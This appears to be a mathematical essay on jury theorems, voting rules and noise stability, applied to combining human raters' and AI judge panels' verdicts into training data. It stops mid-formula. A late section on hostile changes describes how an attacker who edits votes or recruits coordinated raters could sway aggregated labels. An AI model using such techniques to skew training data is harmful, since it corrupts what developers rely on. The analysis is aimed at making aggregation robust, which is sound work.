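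Adding two voters to a group of $2k+1$ shows why the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows. The new voters can change the result only if the others split $k+1$ to $k$. The chance that they turn a wrong majority into a right one is proportional to $p^{k+2}(1-p)^{k+1}$, and the chance that they do the reverse is proportional to $p^{k+1}(1-p)^{k+2}$. The first is $p/(1-p)$ times the second, so at $p = 0.6$ the new voters correct the result 1.5 times as often as they make it wrong. When $p$ is below one half, they make it wrong more often than they correct it.

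We can't tell from the votes alone whether the voters' average accuracy is above or below one half. In *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, Goodin and Estlund use the theorem to infer accuracy from the vote share. If 60% of a large electorate chose one option, average accuracy must be either 0.60 or 0.40. To decide between the two, we need other evidence about how accurate the voters are.

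### Unequal accuracy

*More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) reviews results showing that the theorem still holds when some voters are more accurate than others. The probability of a correct majority still approaches one as the group grows if average accuracy stays above one half by a fixed amount. The average can even approach one half, provided the gap shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a given average above one half, the majority is least likely to be right when all voters are equally accurate. Three voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time, while three voters with accuracies of 100%, 100% and 10% have the same average and always produce a correct majority. Arrhenius and Markström warn against reading this as a benefit of diversity, because the two perfect voters form a correct majority by themselves.

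When voters differ in accuracy, a larger group is not always better. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) gives the example of a central bank committee in which two members have been right 90% of the time and three have been right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong member alone. Ignoring the weaker three would also be a mistake. The best rule gives each vote the weight $\log\bigl(p_i/(1-p_i)\bigr)$, so each strong member has about 5.4 times the weight of a weak one. The two strong members then prevail whenever they agree, a majority of the weaker three decides when they don't, and the committee is right 92.7% of the time.

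Setting these weights requires a track record. A central bank can check forecasts against actual inflation, but an AI developer who asks raters which answer to the biased manager is better usually has nothing to check their judgments against.

### Strategic voting

Condorcet also assumed that people vote for the option they believe is correct. Even a voter who wants only a correct result may have a reason to vote differently, because a vote changes the outcome only when the other votes are tied.

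Suppose nine raters vote on whether an answer is harmful, and half of all answers are harmful. Each rater correctly judges 90% of harmful answers to be harmful, but also misjudges 40% of harmless ones as harmful. A rater who judges an answer harmful should, on that evidence alone, put the chance of harm at 69%. But her vote changes the result only if the other eight split four to four, and four "harmless" verdicts would be very unlikely for a harmful answer. Given that split, the chance of harm is about 4% even with her own judgment included, so she should vote "harmless" despite that judgment.

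If everyone reasoned this way, the votes would carry no information. That outcome isn't stable either, because her reasoning assumes that the others vote honestly. The usual remedy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), is to change the voting rule. Here, honest voting becomes rational if the group calls an answer harmful only when seven of the nine flag it. This also raises the group's accuracy with honest votes from 87% to 96%, because simple majority was the wrong rule for raters who flag too much.

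This problem is probably minor in AI training, and it is much less serious than correlated error. Raters seldom know how a developer will combine their reports, and a rater in a large group is so unlikely to cast the deciding vote that even a slight preference for honesty outweighs the incentive to misreport.

### Correlated error and the effective number of votes

Let each vote be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, with variance $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, and let any two votes have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the share of correct votes adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

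$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\,r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

The share among $m$ independent votes has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With 1,000 votes and $r = 0.1$, this is $1000/100.9$, or about 9.9. A million votes gives just under 10, because the formula cannot exceed $1/r$.

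The effective number describes how much the share of correct votes varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. For example, two crowds of 1,001 people, each with $p = 0.6$ and $r = 0.1$, have the same effective number. In the first, everyone copies a single source on a tenth of the questions and judges independently on the rest, and the majority is right 96% of the time. In the second, some questions are easier than others, so the chance of a correct vote varies smoothly around 60% (following a beta distribution), and the majority is right about 74% of the time, roughly what ten independent voters would achieve.

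In 1992 Krishna Ladha proved a lower bound on the majority's accuracy that requires no information about correlations beyond the pairwise ones. As Arrhenius and Markström state it, if $d = n(\bar p - 1/2)$ and $V$ is the variance of the number of correct votes, the majority is right with probability at least $d^2/(V+d^2)$. For 1,000 voters with an average accuracy of 0.6, the bound is 97.7% if they are independent and 29% if $r = 0.1$. The two crowds above show how loose the bound can be. Negative correlation raises it, because one person's mistakes then tend to coincide with another's correct answers.

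Secret ballots don't make votes independent, because people who never speak to each other still read the same evidence, share a language and may sit in the same hot room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can restore independence by considering only questions on which these shared influences are the same, but some of the influences will be misleading, and on those questions people will be wrong more often than right.

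Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) avoid the dilemma by assuming only that helpful circumstances are at least as common as equally misleading ones. Under this assumption, large crowds are more accurate than small groups but still fallible. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions, and 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where a fluent answer hides a mistake. A single rater is right 62% of the time overall. As the crowd grows, its accuracy rises toward 80% but no higher, because a huge crowd is almost always wrong on the misleading questions.

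### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use language models in place of human raters, and they may have several models vote, hoping to cancel out individual models' errors. The verdicts can then become training data for another model. Three studies from 2026 measured how independent such votes are.

The simplest kind of panel is one model voting several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes by small Qwen3 models on one benchmark. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. A statistical model of correlated votes that uses a beta distribution, as in the second crowd above, predicted the accuracy of these panels to within two percentage points.

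Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge how one sentence relates to another. For each of the 1,000 items, the most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

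Shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall on these items. Changing the wording made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Weighting the judges by accuracy or estimating each judge's error pattern recovered at most 11% of the shortfall across four datasets.

Kohli also estimates that ten human labels are worth four to six independent votes, about twice the figure for the models. The design of this comparison favours the people because it defines their most common answer as correct, so the data can show mistakes shared by most models but not those shared by most people.

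Newer models are more accurate, but their errors haven't become more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. The three models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes carried only as much information as 1.4 independent votes. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a dataset of safety preferences, average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Using frontier models from different companies helped little, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

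The results also show why the effective number of votes is a poor measure of quality. On RewardBench, five small open models had an effective number of 2.8, twice that of the three frontier models, but their majority was right only 70.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the frontier models. Adding the five to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the best three alone. On the safety data, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

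Correlation between votes misleads researchers most clearly when they count each vote as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers from one category of the benchmark and had ten judges (five models with two prompts each) vote on them. In 28% of the draws, the difference between the better and worse answers was statistically significant when all 1,000 votes were treated as independent, but not when each pair was treated as one observation. Statistical significance would be inflated in the same way in a simulated public opinion survey where one language model plays a thousand respondents.

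### Which voting rules estimate the truth

With two options and equally accurate, independent voters, majority rule is the best estimator. With three or more options, someone has to choose a rule. Condorcet looked for the result that would make the observed votes most likely, an approach statisticians now call maximum likelihood estimation. Young illustrates it with a vote of 55 to 45 among people who are each right 60% of the time. This vote is $(0.6/0.4)^{10} \approx 58$ times more likely if the option with 55 votes is correct than if the other one is.

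For a ranking of several options, let each voter order each pair correctly with probability $p$, independently of the other pairs. Count the pairwise votes that agree with a candidate ranking $R$ and call the total its support, $s(R)$. If there are $M$ pairwise votes in all, the probability of the observed votes is proportional to

$$p^{\,s(R)}(1-p)^{M-s(R)},$$

so the likeliest ranking is the one with the most support. This is the Kemeny rule. Condorcet solved the case of three options but became confused beyond that, and it took two centuries before Young completed the argument.

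We can apply it to the 23 ballots on the biased manager, where the majorities form a cycle. The last column assumes that $p = 0.6$ and that all six rankings were equally likely beforehand.

| Ranking | Support (of 69) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warn, Persuade, Object | 39 | 52% |
| Persuade, Object, Warn | 37 | 23% |
| Persuade, Warn, Object | 36 | 15% |
| Object, Warn, Persuade | 33 | 5% |
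| Warn, Object, Persuade | 32 | 3% |
| Object, Persuade, Warn | 30 | 1% |

The Kemeny ranking is barely more likely than not to be the true ranking. Young (1988) points out in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that the most likely ranking doesn't always start with the option most likely to be best. An option's probability of being best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that place it first. At $p = 0.6$, this is 55% for *Warn* and 39% for *Persuade*. But if voters are right 54% of the time or less, *Persuade* is more likely to be best.

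More generally, according to *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, the option most likely to be best is the Borda winner when voters' accuracy is close to one half. When accuracy is close to one, it is an option whose worst head-to-head result is at least as good as any other option's worst. The right rule therefore depends on how noisy the voters are, even when everyone accepts that there is a common truth.

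In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) start from a voting rule rather than a noise model and ask whether any pattern of noise would make that rule the maximum likelihood estimator. They require the votes to be independent given the truth and to follow the same distribution, because without independence every rule would trivially qualify.

Every rule that awards points for positions is a maximum likelihood estimator under some model of noise in the ballots, both for picking a winner and for producing a ranking. For picking a winner, the proof assumes that a ballot's probability doubles with each point it gives to the truly best option. Under the Borda count with three options, the best option then comes first on 4/7 of ballots, second on 2/7 and last on 1/7. The ballots are independent, so their probabilities multiply and the points add up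 in the exponent. The option with the highest total score is therefore the maximum likelihood estimate of the best option.

If the same result is most likely given each of two separate groups of votes, it must also be most likely given all the votes combined. A rule that breaks this condition can't be a maximum likelihood estimator under any independent noise. Bucklin's rule, which looks for an option that most voters rank first, then one that most rank in their top two, and so on, breaks it for both winners and rankings. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example in which a group of three voters and a group of four both elect option $a$, but the seven together elect $b$. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, satisfies the condition for rankings but not for winners.

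Passing this test shows only that a rule picks the likeliest answer under some noise pattern, which may look nothing like the way real people make mistakes. A rule that fails can still find the truth once there are enough votes, even if it misses the likeliest answer on some sets of votes.

### How many votes a rule needs

Caragiannis and colleagues therefore compare voting rules by how many votes each needs to recover the true ranking. They prove that, under Mallows noise around one true ranking, the Kemeny rule needs the fewest votes of any rule. They also prove that the number of votes needed grows logarithmically for all pairwise-majority-consistent rules, and that no rule can improve on this growth.

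A short calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a voter orders neighbouring options correctly two thirds of the time, and options further apart more often than that. By a standard inequality (Hoeffding's), the majority gets any given pair wrong with probability at most $e^{-n/18}$. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs among $m$ options, so the chance that any majority is wrong is at most

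$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\,e^{-n/18}.$$

To keep this below 5%, about 120 votes are enough for 10 options, 210 for 100 options and 290 for 1,000.

Plurality is much worse at recovering the bottom of the ranking. With the same noise, the worst of ten options comes first on about one ballot in 1,000, and the worst of thirty on about one in a billion. This matters little to a developer who needs only the best answer, since Caragiannis and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that plurality is close to optimal for finding a single correct option.

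The form of the ballot also affects how many voters are needed to recover the true ranking. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2017) studies voters who only mark the options they approve of. Recovering the full ranking takes exponentially many voters if everyone approves the same fixed number of options, whatever that number is, but only polynomially many if each voter approves a random number.

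All these counts assume Mallows noise, but real errors may follow another pattern. In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah look for a rule that finds the truth under any noise that makes rankings closer to the truth more common, however closeness is measured. Within a large family that contains most well-known rules, only the modal ranking rule does this. It returns whichever complete ranking appears most often.

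Suppose the true ranking is *Object*, *Warn*, *Persuade*, and 25% of ballots report it exactly. The three rankings that place *Warn* above *Object* each appear on 20% of ballots, and the other two each appear on 7.5%. *Warn* might be favored because its neutral tone is perhaps easy to like at first glance. *Warn* then beats *Object* by 60% to 40%, so head-to-head majorities will get the order wrong however many people vote. The modal rule still gets it right, because it can tolerate directional error as long as the true ranking is the one reported most often.

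However, the modal rule can need an enormous number of votes. Ten options have 3.6 million possible rankings, so in a small survey every ballot may be different. With the Mallows noise used above, a rough calculation suggests that the modal rule needs about 11,000 votes to recover a ranking of ten options with 95% confidence, while the Kemeny rule needs about 120. For twenty options, the figures are about 14 million and 150. OpenAI's participants ranked only four answers at a time, which allows 24 rankings, so the modal rule would be practical there.

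### Whether values have a correct answer

Everything so far assumes that some fact makes one voting result correct. Caragiannis and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds in political elections, and they recommend their rule for crowdsourced estimates of quality.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that jury theorems don't need moral truths independent of human minds. A standard that a society has constructed for itself would be enough, as long as it was in place before the vote and didn't depend on who voted or how. A rater asked how an AI should answer the manager could then be right or wrong about what the society's own principles require. Someone who thinks that moral judgments only express feelings would reject even this weaker assumption.

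An unclear question can be a greater obstacle to applying jury theorems than metaphysical doubts about whether a correct answer exists. In a presidential election, it may be unclear whether voters should choose the candidate who best serves the public good or the one who best satisfies citizens' preferences. Raters who understand "helpful" or "harmful" differently are likewise answering different questions, so they have no common accuracy $p$.

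Young defends Condorcet by pointing to cases where people share a goal but disagree about the means, as when central bankers who all want growth disagree about interest rates. Some questions about AI behaviour are like this. If all raters want the manager to hire fairly, it is a matter of fact whether *Object*, *Warn* or *Persuade* makes that most likely. But the raters may be poor judges of what changes a stranger's mind, and if their accuracy is below one half, adding more raters makes the result worse.

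Young also argues that we can justify the Kemeny rule without a common truth, as a fair compromise between people who want different things. This justification answers the objection but gives up the accuracy guarantees. If 60% of people prefer *Warn* because it suits their values and 40% prefer *Object* because it suits theirs, nobody has made a mistake. The votes would be split the same way if there were a shared truth and either 60% or only 40% of people had identified it.

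A different family of jury theorems applies to people who want different things but can misjudge what serves them. Each voter tries to identify the option that is better for them, and the correct result is the option that is better for most people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that majorities can become increasingly reliable by this standard too, under assumptions much like Condorcet's.

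A majority vote needs many more voters to be reliable when people's interests differ than when one option is best for everyone. Suppose *Warn* is better for 60% of people and *Object* for the rest, and everyone identifies their own interest correctly 60% of the time. *Warn* then receives an expected 52% of the votes, with 36 points from people it suits and 16 from people who choose it by mistake. A majority of 1,001 such voters picks *Warn* about 90% of the time. If *Warn* were better for everyone and individual accuracy stayed the same, the majority's chance of error would be about one in twelve billion. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (2024) identifies the same two obstacles, weak information and camps of nearly equal size, in a model with strategic voters.

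In these versions, the correct answer also depends on who votes. A developer who hires different raters may get a different answer even if every rater judges their own interests perfectly, because what is better for most of one group may be worse for most of the other. Adding raters reduces the error only if the new raters come from the population whose interests are supposed to count.

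## Random and directional error in a choice between two options

If people who choose *Object* or *Warn* simply want different things, there is no common truth to find by voting. We can still apply the noise-free standard and ask how often error changes the winner. With two options, we can answer this mathematically and quite precisely.

### Noise stability

Let $x_i$ be person $i$'s true preference, with 1 for *Object* and −1 for *Warn*. Let $y_i$ be the report, which is wrong with probability $e$, independently of everything else. A rule $f$ turns the whole list of votes into a winner, also written as 1 or −1. O'Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, defines the *noise stability* of the rule as

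$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(y)] = \Pr[f(x)=f(y)] - \Pr[f(x)\neq f(y)].$$

A stability of 1 means that errors never change the winner, and 0 means that the reports identify the true winner no better than a coin toss. Calculating stability requires an assumption about the true preferences, usually that each person is equally likely to prefer either option, independently of everyone else.

For three people, we can write majority rule as a formula:

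$$f(x) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3.$$

The average of $x_iy_i$ is $1-2e$, so a term with $k$ votes in it adds its squared coefficient times $(1-2e)^k$ to the stability. The total is $\tfrac34(1-2e)+\tfrac14(1-2e)^3$. With an error rate of 1%, this is 0.970, so errors change the winner 1.5% of the time, compared with 1% if one person decided alone.

In larger groups the figure rises further, towards a limit. Add up the true votes, add up the reports, and divide each total by $\sqrt{n}$. By the central limit theorem, the two totals approximately follow normal distributions with variance 1 and a correlation of $1-2e$. We can picture them as the positions of one random point measured along two lines through the origin, where the angle $\theta$ between the lines satisfies $\cos\theta = 1-2e$. The totals have opposite signs when the point falls in either of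 two wedges of angle $\theta$. The point is equally likely to lie in every direction, so

$$\Pr[\text{winner changes}] = \frac{2\theta}{2\pi} = \frac{\arccos(1-2e)}{\pi}.$$

This is about 6% for $e = 0.01$, 14% for $e = 0.05$ and 24% for $e = 0.14$. People departed from their usual choice roughly 1% of the time in the easy kidney cases and roughly 14% of the time in the controversial ones.

For small $e$ the formula is close to $\frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{e}$, so a developer must cut the error rate to a quarter to halve the chance of a wrong winner. The square root arises because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Among 10,000 evenly split people, the true margin is typically about 100 votes. An error rate of 1% alters about 100 reports, each of which moves the margin by two votes in either direction, for a typical net shift of 20. In a group 100 times larger, both the margin and the shift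 are typically ten times larger, so the chance of a wrong winner stays the same.

When the winner changes, the contest was usually almost tied. In this example, the true margin in such cases averages between 12 and 13 votes, as in a split of 5,006 to 4,994. Under the noise-free standard, each such change is a failure, although almost as many people wanted the recorded winner as the true one.

### The Majority Is Stablest theorem

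No reasonable rule does much better than majority rule on this test. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved this in what mathematicians call the Majority Is Stablest theorem. Call a voter's *influence* the probability that changing that one vote would change the winner, when everyone votes by coin toss. In a majority vote among 1,001 people, each has an influence of about 2.5%. For any error rate $e$ below one half and any small tolerance $\delta$, the theorem provides a limit on influence such that every balanced rule within that limit satisfies

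$$\Pr[\text{winner changes}] \;\geq\; \frac{\arccos(1-2e)}{\pi} - \delta.$$

A *balanced* rule gives each option an equal chance of winning when people vote by coin toss. Balance excludes a rule that always returns *Object*, and the limit on influence excludes a dictator. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, shows that no balanced rule is more stable than letting one person decide. If we write any balanced rule as a formula like the one above, every term contains at least one vote, so noise multiplies each term's contribution by $1-2e$ or less. Only a rule that always follows or always reverses a single vote reaches that maximum.

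The theorem also assumes that true preferences are independent and evenly split. Mossel and his co-authors prove a more general version for uneven votes, in which the most stable rule is a majority vote with a different threshold. For example, if each person prefers *Object* with probability 55%, a balanced rule would elect *Object* only when it received at least about 55% of the votes. Few developers would want that rule, so the general version gives little support to ordinary majority rule in a lopsided contest.

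Some other rules do as well as simple majority. According to *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012), the only low-influence rules that nearly reach the limit are close to weighted majorities, in which some votes count more than others.

Stability alone is a weak reason to adopt a rule, but majority rule has another advantage that doesn't depend on coin-toss voters. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) ask which rules guarantee that at least one person agrees with the outcome more than half the time, however people's preferences are distributed. Simple majority with an odd number of voters gives this guarantee because more than half of the group agrees with every outcome, so the average rate of agreement exceeds one half, and at least one person's rate must too. They prove that it is the only rule that does so while treating all voters alike.

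### When one option has a real lead

Kalai (2018) concedes in *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games* that the assumption that people vote by coin toss is far from realistic. He helped start this line of research in the 1990s by asking how often an election's result would change if 1% of votes were miscounted. O'Donnell defends the assumption as a basis for comparing voting rules when we know nothing else about the voters.

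It is also close to the hardest case for majority rule. Suppose a fraction $s$ of people truly prefer *Object* and everyone misreports with probability $e$. The expected recorded share is

$$s(1-e) + (1-s)e = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\left(s-\tfrac12\right).$$

Random error multiplies the expected lead by $1-2e$ but doesn't reverse it. With 55% support and a 14% error rate, *Object* should receive 53.6% of the recorded votes, so by the law of large numbers it will almost certainly win if the group is large enough. The table gives the approximate chance that a 14% error rate changes the winner, with ties settled by a coin toss.

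| True support for *Object* | 100 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 42% | 26% | 2% |
| 52% | 34% | 9% | 0.002% |
| 55% | 15% | 0.05% | practically never |

Even an error rate of 40% leaves a fifth of the lead. A true share of 55% then becomes 51%, which is enough for *Object* to win about 98% of the time with 10,000 people.

This is reassuring for large surveys on questions where one option is clearly more popular, but many winners have only a small lead. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) tested many kinds of elections and found many whose winners were very sensitive to random noise. In AI training, developers often seek out contested requests, and the kidney studies suggest that people are also least consistent on these. If 52 people, as in the second of those studies, truly split 28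 to 24 and each misreported their preference 14% of the time, one round of voting would produce the wrong winner about 28% of the time.

### When one side misreports more often

So far both sides have made mistakes at the same rate. Now suppose that 55% of people truly prefer *Object*, that 15% of them report *Warn*, and that only 2% of those who prefer *Warn* report *Object*. The recorded share for *Object* is

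$$0.55 \times 0.85 + 0.45 \times 0.02 = 0.4765,$$

or about 47.7%, so *Warn* wins. The average error rate is only 9%, far below the 40% that majority rule could withstand when errors were equally common on both sides.

A larger group makes this result worse. With 100 people, *Object* still wins by chance about 20% of the time. With 1,000 people, it wins 0.4% of the time, and with 10,000, it practically never wins.

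In general, if supporters of the leading option misreport at rate $a$ and supporters of the other option at rate $b$, the expected result reverses when

$$sa - (1-s)b > s - \tfrac12.$$

The left side is the leading option's net loss of votes, and the right side is its lead over one half. When $b$ is 2%, an $a$ of 11% is enough to reverse a true majority of 55%, and an $a$ of 6% is enough to reverse one of 52%.

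If we know both error rates, we can undo the damage. Epidemiologists have the same problem when an imperfect test misses some cases of a disease and wrongly flags some healthy people. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the standard correction, which in our notation is

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\text{recorded share} - b}{1 - a - b}.$$

Here it gives $(0.4765 - 0.02)/0.83 = 0.55$, the true share. But a developer who knew only that 9% of reports were wrong, and assumed the same error rate on both sides, would estimate the share at 47.1% and still declare *Warn* the winner. Correcting for equal error rates below one half widens the recorded lead, so it can never change the winner.

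Retests can reveal unequal error rates if supporters of *Object* slip at random, but not if the same 15% misreport every time.

Random errors can also become directional after people have given their answers. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (Blom, Conway and colleagues, 2020) examines elections that use the single transferable vote, where the main effect of a random error is to invalidate a ballot. Supporters of some candidates tend to list many preferences, which gives an error more chances to spoil their ballots. If each entry has a 1% chance of a fatal error, a ballot with one entry survives 99% of the time and a ballot with 20 entries only 82% of the time. A developer who discards incomplete or inconsistent rankings could introduce the same kind of bias if people who favour one kind of answer also tend to give longer or more complicated rankings.

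### Voting by country or group first

Developers who collect reports from several countries might hold a majority vote within each country and then a majority vote among the countries. The US Electoral College works similarly, since nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state.

O'Donnell calculates that, with 51 blocs of equal size and very small error rates, errors are about 5.7 times as likely to change the winner as they are in a single majority vote. We can see where the number comes from by following one error upwards. Let $q = \frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{e}$ be the chance that errors change the winner within a bloc. A changed bloc matters only if the other 50 are tied 25 to 25, which has a probability of about 0.112 when each bloc is a coin toss. Any of the 51 blocs could be the one that changes, so the total chance is about

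$$51 \times 0.112 \times q \approx 5.7\,q.$$

With 19 equal countries, the number from which OpenAI recruited participants, the same calculation gives a factor of about 3.5.

These factors hold only when $e$ is so small that two blocs rarely change at once. At ordinary error rates the penalty is smaller, because a single majority vote is already fairly unstable. When there are many blocs, Mossel's analysis amounts to applying the $\arccos$ formula twice, first to individuals and then to blocs:

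| Error rate | Winner changes, single vote | Winner changes, two stages | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6% | 16% | 2.5 |
| 5% | 14% | 25% | 1.7 |
| 14% | 24% | 33% | 1.3 |

Evidence from real elections also suggests that deciding an election in two stages makes close results more common. Heilman (2021), in *Designing Stable Elections*, reports a computer simulation using the real sizes of the US states, in which the penalty was still more than fourfold. He also lists how few votes would have changed the results of past elections. In 1976, Jimmy Carter won the popular vote by 1.7 million, but changing 12,791 votes in Ohio and Mississippi would have reversed the outcome. There is at least one exception. In 1880, about 1,000 changed votes could have reversed the popular vote, while reversing the Electoral College result required 8,416. Geruso and Spears (2020), in *The Risk of Narrow,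 Disputable Results in the U.S. Electoral College*, use models fitted to election data instead of coin tosses, and find that the Electoral College makes extremely close results very likely when a comparable popular vote would not.

However, a second stage can also protect against error if opinion differs sharply between groups. For example, suppose there are 19 countries with 1,000 raters each, and 58% prefer *Object* in 12 of them while 64% prefer *Warn* in the other seven. In a single vote of all raters, *Warn* leads by only 9,520 to 9,480, and a 14% error rate would change the winner about 38% of the time. In the two-stage vote, *Object* wins by 12 countries to seven, and the same errors would almost never change the result in even one country.

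The two methods choose different winners in this example even if every report is accurate. The popular vote and the Electoral College can also choose different winners. In *Inversions in US Presidential Elections*, Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2019) estimate that the popular vote winner would lose the presidency 40% of the time when the popular vote is within one percentage point. Before comparing how stable the methods are, a developer therefore has to decide whether people or countries should have equal weight.

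Giving countries equal weight is a reasonable goal when most raters come from a few places, and it doesn't require a second vote. A developer can weight each person so that every country has the same total, then hold one weighted majority vote. If opinion is evenly split and no individual has a large weight, errors change the winner with the same probability as in a simple majority, because the weighted totals with and without errors still have a correlation of $1-2e$. But when one option has a real lead, unequal individual weights make the vote less reliable. If 900 raters come from one country and 100 from another, giving the two countries equal weight makes the 1,000 raters about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones.

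A stronger reason for separate votes is that errors may be shared within a country. If a bad translation makes almost everyone in one country choose *Warn*, a two-stage vote limits the damage to that country's vote. But a much smaller translation error can also flip that country's vote, by moving support for *Object* from 51% to 49%. Separate votes also make sense if the developer is willing to let the AI behave differently in different countries, in which case no second stage is needed.

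### Hostile changes

An attacker who can choose which reports to alter does far more harm than random error. Suppose the attacker sees all the votes and can change $k$ of them. Heilman shows that, among balanced rules with an odd number of voters, majority rule has the fewest combinations of votes in which the attacker can change the winner. Unlike the Majority Is Stablest theorem, this result holds for groups of any odd size and needs no limit on each voter's influence. A dictatorship is the worst rule by this measure, because the attacker can always change the winner by changing the dictator's vote.

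The proof represents each possible combination of $n$ votes as a corner of an $n$-dimensional cube, with edges joining combinations that differ in one vote. A balanced rule assigns half of the corners to each option. The attacker succeeds whenever the true votes are within $k$ steps of a corner assigned to the other option, so the most secure rule has the fewest corners that close to the other option's half. Harper's inequality identifies the sets of corners with the fewest neighbours outside them. Among sets containing half of the corners, one of these is the set where *Object* has more votes than *Warn* and so wins under majority rule. The same argument applies to *Warn*, and repeating it one step at a time extends the result from one changed vote to $k$.

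Even the best balanced rule offers limited protection against an attacker when a group is evenly split. If 1,001 voters each decide by coin toss, changing ten well-chosen votes is enough to reverse the majority about 47% of the time. Random error at a rate of 1% also alters about ten votes, but it changes the winner only about 6% of the time. A clear lead helps against an attacker too, who would need to change 50 votes to overturn a result of 550 to 451.

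Some voting rules are more secure than majority rule against certain kinds of attacker. Someone who can't edit the finished dataset might recruit a group of raters in advance and tell them how to vote. If a million other people vote by coin toss, 2,000 recruits voting together can decide a majority vote about 95% of the time. Kalai describes a rule, found by Ajtai and Linial in 1993, that no fixed group among $n$ voters can reliably influence unless it has at least on the order of $n/\log^2 n$ members. For large $n$, this is far more than the roughly $\sqrt{n}$ recruits needed to sway a majority vote.

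## Random error in rankings: Borda count against pairwise majority

With two options, random error shrinks the leader's expected majority but can't reverse it, as long as both sides make mistakes equally often. In rankings of many options, the two sides often make mistakes at different rates, because people are more likely to swap two options they rank next to each other than two they rank far apart. If A's supporters rank B just below A, while B's supporters rank A last, A loses more votes to error than it gains.

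Kahng and colleagues analyzed how random error affects voting rules under the noise-free standard. In their model, a program predicts each person's true ranking from that person's earlier choices. The predictions follow the Mallows model, with independent errors and the same noise parameter $\varphi$ for everyone. They had the food-donation charity's predicted rankings in mind, but the mathematics also applies to people who rank the options themselves and make independent errors.

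### From prediction accuracy to a noise parameter

Developers can't observe $\varphi$, but they can measure how often a program predicts a comparison correctly. In the Mallows model, two neighbouring options come out in the right order with probability $1/(1+\varphi)$. Setting this to a measured accuracy of 90% gives $\varphi = 0.11$. That value is implausibly low, because options ten places apart would then come out in the wrong order only about once in 400 million predictions. Most test comparisons involve options that are not neighbours, which are easier to order, so 90% accuracy on them implies a higher $\varphi$.

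Kahng and colleagues therefore add a second parameter, $\kappa$. They treat the measured accuracy $\beta$ as the chance of correctly ordering a person's top option and the option in position $\kappa$, and they prove that

$$\beta = \frac{\kappa}{1-\varphi^{\kappa}} - \frac{\kappa-1}{1-\varphi^{\kappa-1}}.$$

For $\kappa = 2$ this reduces to $1/(1+\varphi)$. At an accuracy of 90%, $\varphi$ is 0.11 for $\kappa = 2$, 0.71 for $\kappa = 10$, and 0.90 for $\kappa = 30$. In the last case the program orders neighbouring options correctly only 53% of the time. Treating every test comparison as involving the top option is a simplification, and $\kappa$ stands for how far apart the compared options typically are. Because its value is unknown, Kahng and colleagues prove their positive result for all values of $\kappa$.

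They could not solve the equation for $\varphi$, so they use an upper bound instead:

$$\varphi \le \left(\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\right)^{1/(2\kappa-1)}.$$

The bound is loose. For 90% accuracy and $\kappa = 10$ it gives 0.89, when the true value is 0.71.

### A large enough Borda lead survives

The main positive theorem concerns two options, $x$ and $y$, where $x$ has the higher average Borda score per person on the true rankings. For any accuracy $\beta$ above one half and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a constant $T$ such that, if the lead is at least $2s$ places and $s \ge T\kappa\log\kappa$, then

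$$\Pr[\text{Borda keeps } x \text{ ahead of } y] \ge 1-\varepsilon^n,$$

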